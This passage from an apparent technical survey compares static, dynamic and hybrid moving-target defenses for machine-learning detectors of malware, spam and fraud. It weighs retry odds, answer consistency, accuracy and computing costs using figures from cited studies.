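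The files are also old, and malware and detectors have changed since. According to Rashid and Such, the DREBIN apps date from 2010 to 2012 and the SLEIPNIR programs from before 2018. The newest AndroZoo apps are from 2018. The number of features probably did not cause the high evasion rates, at least for ordinary networks. In a side experiment with two such networks, reducing DREBIN and SLEIPNIR to 500 features each left the rates at 99 to 100 percent.

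In another respect, the tests favored the defenses, because the attackers did not know that they faced a moving target. Rashid and Such did design a substitute attack that allowed for a moving target by prioritizing files that evaded several kinds of model. It raised the evasion rate from about 50 percent to more than 65 percent against most defenses on the Android datasets. An attacker who knew the type of defense could also have tailored the query attacks, for instance by repeating queries to StratDef or watching for changes in Morphence.

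No other group appears to have repeated the comparison. A newer Android detector, *MTDroid* (2024), trains a pool of different kinds of models on separate data, regularly rebuilds the pool, and combines several of the models to classify an app. Its designers report better robustness than earlier methods on three datasets. The design follows two of Rashid and Such's main recommendations, to vary the models and to replace them regularly. But MTDroid differs from earlier methods in several ways at once, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from replacing the models.

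## What changing the answer costs: retries, consistency, accuracy and computing

How much a varying answer hinders an attacker depends on how many successes the attack needs. Suppose an altered file gets past one of the five models in a dynamic defense, and the system draws each model equally often. Each submission passes with probability p = 0.2. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of N submissions passes is

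1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is 89 percent for ten submissions. The chance that all of them pass is p^N, or about one in ten million.

A hybrid defense could use the same five models one after another, each for a long interval. The table compares ten submissions of the file in quick succession, so that the defense does not change models between them.

| Result of ten submissions | Dynamic defense | Hybrid defense, attacker starts at an arbitrary time | Hybrid defense, attacker found the file by probing the current model |
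|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passes | 89% | 20% | 100% |
| All ten pass | 0.00001% | 20% | 100% |
| Average number that pass | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The first two columns of results have the same average, but the hybrid defense concentrates the successes in one interval. In the last column, the file passes every time until the switch, and perhaps after it.

A hybrid defense also controls how often a failed file gets another chance. If the model switches every hour and the file has a one-in-five probability of evading each new model, the attacker has to try five models on average, which means waiting about four hours. Under the dynamic defense, five attempts may take a few seconds.

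### An intrusion, a spam campaign and a repeated fraud

An intruder who wants to plant one program on a network needs only one success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, 21 attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Their attacker never improves the input and sees only the classifier's final answers.

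One study compared randomized defenses with deterministic versions that reuse the same random draw for every query. If a randomized classifier answers an input correctly with probability q, it does so N times in a row with probability q^N, which falls with every attempt. A deterministic version is always right or always wrong on a given input, so retrying that input doesn't change the result.

One defense they tested was randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the network and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. Against a persistent attacker, the random version was less robust than the fixed one at every size, including the usual 100 copies. A large vote has only a small chance of error, but the chance of at least one error grows with each retry.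 If the network is right on 60 percent of the noisy copies of an image, a vote of 100 is wrong about 2.2 percent of the time. An attacker who submits the image 100 times then has an 89 percent chance of at least one error.

Lucas and colleagues limit the argument to attackers for whom queries are cheap and carry little risk. Suppose instead that each failed attempt gets the intruder locked out with probability c. The chance of getting in before a lockout is

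p / (p + (1 − p)c).

If each attempt independently has a 20 percent chance of evading the classifier, an attacker who keeps retrying has a 71 percent chance of succeeding before being locked out when one failure in ten leads to a lockout, 33 percent when half do, and 20 percent when all do. A dynamic defense is therefore better suited to a system that acts on failed attempts than to one that only rejects them.

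About 2,000 of every 10,000 copies of a message get past the dynamic defense, so a spammer who needs volume can make up the difference by sending five times as many. But the random draw makes the campaign easier to notice, because the filter will almost certainly flag one of the first few copies. If it recognizes the others as copies of the same message, it can block them and remove those it has already delivered. Under a hybrid defense, a message that evades the current models goes unflagged until the defense switches models. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, reports that randomness in both training and use made a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, more robust on spam and intrusion data. Because a spammer's yield depends on the average pass rate, that kind of gain matters more to a spammer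 than the variation in the filter's answers.

A fraudster who reuses one pattern of card payments needs it to work repeatedly, and the bank may close the account at the first detection. If each payment independently evades detection with probability p, an average of p/(1 − p) payments succeed before the first detection. That average is 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 19 at p = 0.95. Rashid and Such measured a repeat evasion rate of about 0.95 for StratDef in one of their Android tests. Choosing a model at random is a strong obstacle to this fraudster only if most of the models reject the pattern.

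Under a hybrid defense, the fraudster can make as many payments as fit into the interval. Whether the pattern still works after that depends on how different the new models are. If each new pool independently had a 79 percent chance of letting the pattern through, which was the average survival rate in Morphence's test on color photographs, the pattern would get past nearly four more pools on average. At the 13 percent rate for handwritten digits, it would usually fail at the first switch.

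### Two answers to one file

Honest users also resubmit files. If one of five equally likely models flags a harmless program, two scans of it disagree 32 percent of the time. A software company might hear that a customer's scanner flagged its installer, then submit the same file to the vendor and see it pass. The company could not tell from the two answers alone whether the vendor had corrected a mistake or the system had drawn a different model.

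This complicates appeals. If the vendor lifts a block after a clean second scan, malware authors can appeal too, and each appeal gives them another draw. A reviewer would have to run all the models on a disputed file, or use a separate procedure that does not depend on the draw.

Audits also become less exact. If an auditor scans 1,000 harmless files, and 100 of them each have a 10 percent chance of causing a false alarm, the expected number of alarms is 10, but one audit could easily count 7 and the next 13 without any change to the system. An auditor with access to the models can avoid this variation by testing each one and weighting its results by the probability that it is selected. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a finite pool of models allows this exact calculation, whereas a defense that adds continuous random noise usually requires sampling.

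Debugging requires a record of which model gave each answer. For a dynamic defense with a fixed pool, a short label is enough because the model is still available to rerun. A hybrid defense must also keep its retired models. If it replaces a pool of ten every hour, its archive grows by 240 models a day. The hybrid defense is more consistent for users, but reproducing its old answers can require more storage.

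In return, the defense's answers change only at known times. A vendor can tell a customer that a file's classification changed with a particular update, as it would for an ordinary antivirus product. The vendor can also test a new pool on a standard set of files before deploying it. In Amich and colleagues' design, the defender can limit each student's overall loss of accuracy, but some files may still be reclassified from "benign" to "malicious".

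Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness also makes a defense's security harder to evaluate. They propose a test for deterministic defenses that searches systematically around an input for points the classifier gets wrong. Because a deterministic defense repeats its errors, developers can examine any that the search finds and check whether a correction works.

### Fixing the draw for each input

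A defender can make the answers repeatable by using a secret function of the input to choose the model, as Kariyappa and colleagues' system does. Users then get the same answer each time, and an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an identical file. In the five-model example, 20 percent of files like the attacker's pass every time and the rest never pass.

But an attacker can make variants of an input. If the defense fixes an independent draw for each variant, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the first ten will pass, the same as for ten retries against a dynamic defense. The attacker can then reuse the successful variant indefinitely, which a dynamic defense would prevent. Giving similar inputs the same draw makes variants less useful to the attacker, but brings back a fixed boundary.

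Choosing between random and fixed versions of a defense can also affect robustness before any retries. Lucas and colleagues tested three randomized defenses against attackers with full access and found little difference between the two versions for two of the defenses. With randomized smoothing, the two versions performed the same once the vote included about five noisy copies.

The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes too. The table shows its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

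| Noise used by DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| New noise for every query | 88% |

Rotating through three recorded noise patterns worked as well as drawing new noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic noise removal, although using only one pattern still caused a large loss of 21 points. These defenses all randomize the input to one classifier, so a pool of separately trained models could benefit more or less from choosing a model at random.

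### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

When a dynamic defense draws its model without looking at the input, its accuracy is the weighted average of the models' accuracies:

accuracy = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₘaₘ,

where αᵢ is the probability of drawing model i and aᵢ is that model's accuracy. Three equally likely models that are right 99, 97 and 92 percent of the time give an accuracy of 96 percent. The best model alone would make a quarter as many mistakes. False alarm rates average in the same way, so a model that flags 10 percent of harmless files and answers a tenth of the queries adds a full percentage point to the system's false alarm rate.

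A majority vote among several models can be more accurate than any one of them, because the others can outvote a model that makes a mistake. If three models are each right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 99.3 percent of the time, while a random draw among them is right only 95 percent of the time. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the difference is smaller. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 experiments, a random draw among four ResNet-18 networks was right on 83.54 percent of unaltered images, and a separately built ensemble that averaged four networks' scores was right on 85.07 percent.

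The mixture's accuracy was 83.54 percent, higher than the 80.96 percent of its first network. Since the mixture's figure is an average that includes the first network's, at least one of the other networks must have been more accurate than the mixture. A defender who cared only about ordinary images would use that network alone.

Choosing a model based on the input can avoid the averaging. With eight of its ten student models adversarially trained, Morphence classified 84.64 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than its base model. Amich and colleagues found that the students without adversarial training, which are more accurate on ordinary images, answered 91 percent of the ordinary queries, so the less accurate students did little harm to overall accuracy.

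### Computing for each query

The clearest advantage of picking one model at random is that only that model has to run. Dbouk and Shanbhag compare the arithmetic needed to classify one image.

| Network | Operations with one of four models | Operations with all four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 81 million | 324 million |
| MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 1.2 billion |
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 4.4 billion |

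Both designs need the same amount of memory, about four times that of a single network, because the system has to keep every model ready in case it is drawn. On a phone or a small sensor, this could matter more than the amount of computation. Rashid and Such suggest that a defender who expects few attacks could use less robust models to reduce the training and storage that StratDef needs.

Morphence has to run all ten students to find the most confident one. Running them in parallel can keep the delay short but requires more hardware. Chen and colleagues' power grid detector also runs its whole pool, because it combines the models' decisions. A hybrid defense could avoid this by using one model for a whole interval, which would take no more computing per query than a static classifier.

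The outlier detector in Morphence-2.0 could save some of this work. With nine adversarially trained students and the stricter of the two published thresholds for flagging an image, the detector sends 92 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to a group with only one student and the other 8 percent to the group of nine. If the system runs only the relevant group, an ordinary image needs an average of 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 9, or about 1.6 student evaluations, plus the detector itself.

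A fair comparison would also give a static defense the same amount of computing. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a single, larger network with adversarial training can match a deterministic ensemble in both robustness and computing needs. A design that runs ten small models should therefore have to beat both one of those models alone and a single larger model that uses ten times as much computing.

### What each new pool costs

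Building a pool takes much longer than training one ordinary model. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this for MorphStrata on one GPU. The table lists the total times in minutes and the attack used to generate the adversarial training examples.

| Data and attack | Undefended model | MorphStrata pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, FGSM | 1.2 | 9.6 | 8 |
| Weather, BIM | 1.2 | 41.6 | 36 |
| Electricity load, FGSM | 5.0 | 29.3 | 6 |
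| Electricity load, BIM | 5.0 | 148.9 | 30 |
| Household energy, FGSM | 1.8 | 29.6 | 17 |
| Household energy, BIM | 1.8 | 159.5 | 91 |

Adversarial training takes most of the time because it has to generate new examples for every student. BIM takes ten steps to make each example and FGSM takes one, so the gap between them is large. The undefended model had no adversarial training, so the ratios overstate how much longer a pool takes to train than one hardened model. Peak graphics memory during training also rose, from 1,277 to 3,279 megabytes on the household energy data.

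MorphStrata builds its pool only once, but a hybrid defense builds a new one at every renewal. If a pool takes 159.5 minutes to build, daily renewal keeps one processor busy 11 percent of the time, while hourly renewal needs three processors running almost continuously.

Malware detectors need some retraining anyway, because malware changes and old models become less accurate. Rashid and Such suggest that a moving target defense could watch for such changes and retire the models they affect. The same training run could then update the detector and change the attacker's target, though a schedule that keeps the detector current may be too slow to interrupt an attack.

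*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that updating a single detector took an average of 0.24 hours without a defense. Adding adversarial examples made from the newer files raised the total to 0.76 hours, even with 30 parallel processes generating them. At that rate, building a pool of ten detectors one after another would take 7.6 hours if each needed its own examples. Rashid and Such list the efficiency and resource requirements of moving target defenses as subjects for further research.

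### The four designs compared

The combined design in the table is a dynamic defense that also replaces its pool from time to time.

| | Static | Dynamic | Hybrid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for the boundary | Every answer stays valid | Takes repeated queries where the models disagree | As easy as static until a switch | Takes repeated queries, and a switch can make earlier answers outdated |
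| Reusing an input that passed | Always works | Works at a steady rate, which may be 100% | Works until the switch and perhaps afterwards | Works at a steady rate, which may change at a switch |
| Retrying an input that failed | Never works | Can work at once if any model in use passes the input | Can work only after a switch | Can work at once or after a switch |
| Consistency for users | Same answer every time | Answers may differ between any two queries | Answers change only at switches | Answers may differ between any two queries, and their frequencies may change at switches |
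| Reproducing an old answer | Rerun the classifier | Requires a record of the draw | Requires the retired models | Requires a record of the draw and the retired models |
| Models run per query | One, or all for a vote | One, unless several vote | One, or all to vote or compare confidence | One, unless several vote |
| Training | Once | Once for each model in the pool | A new model or pool for every switch | A new pool for every switch |
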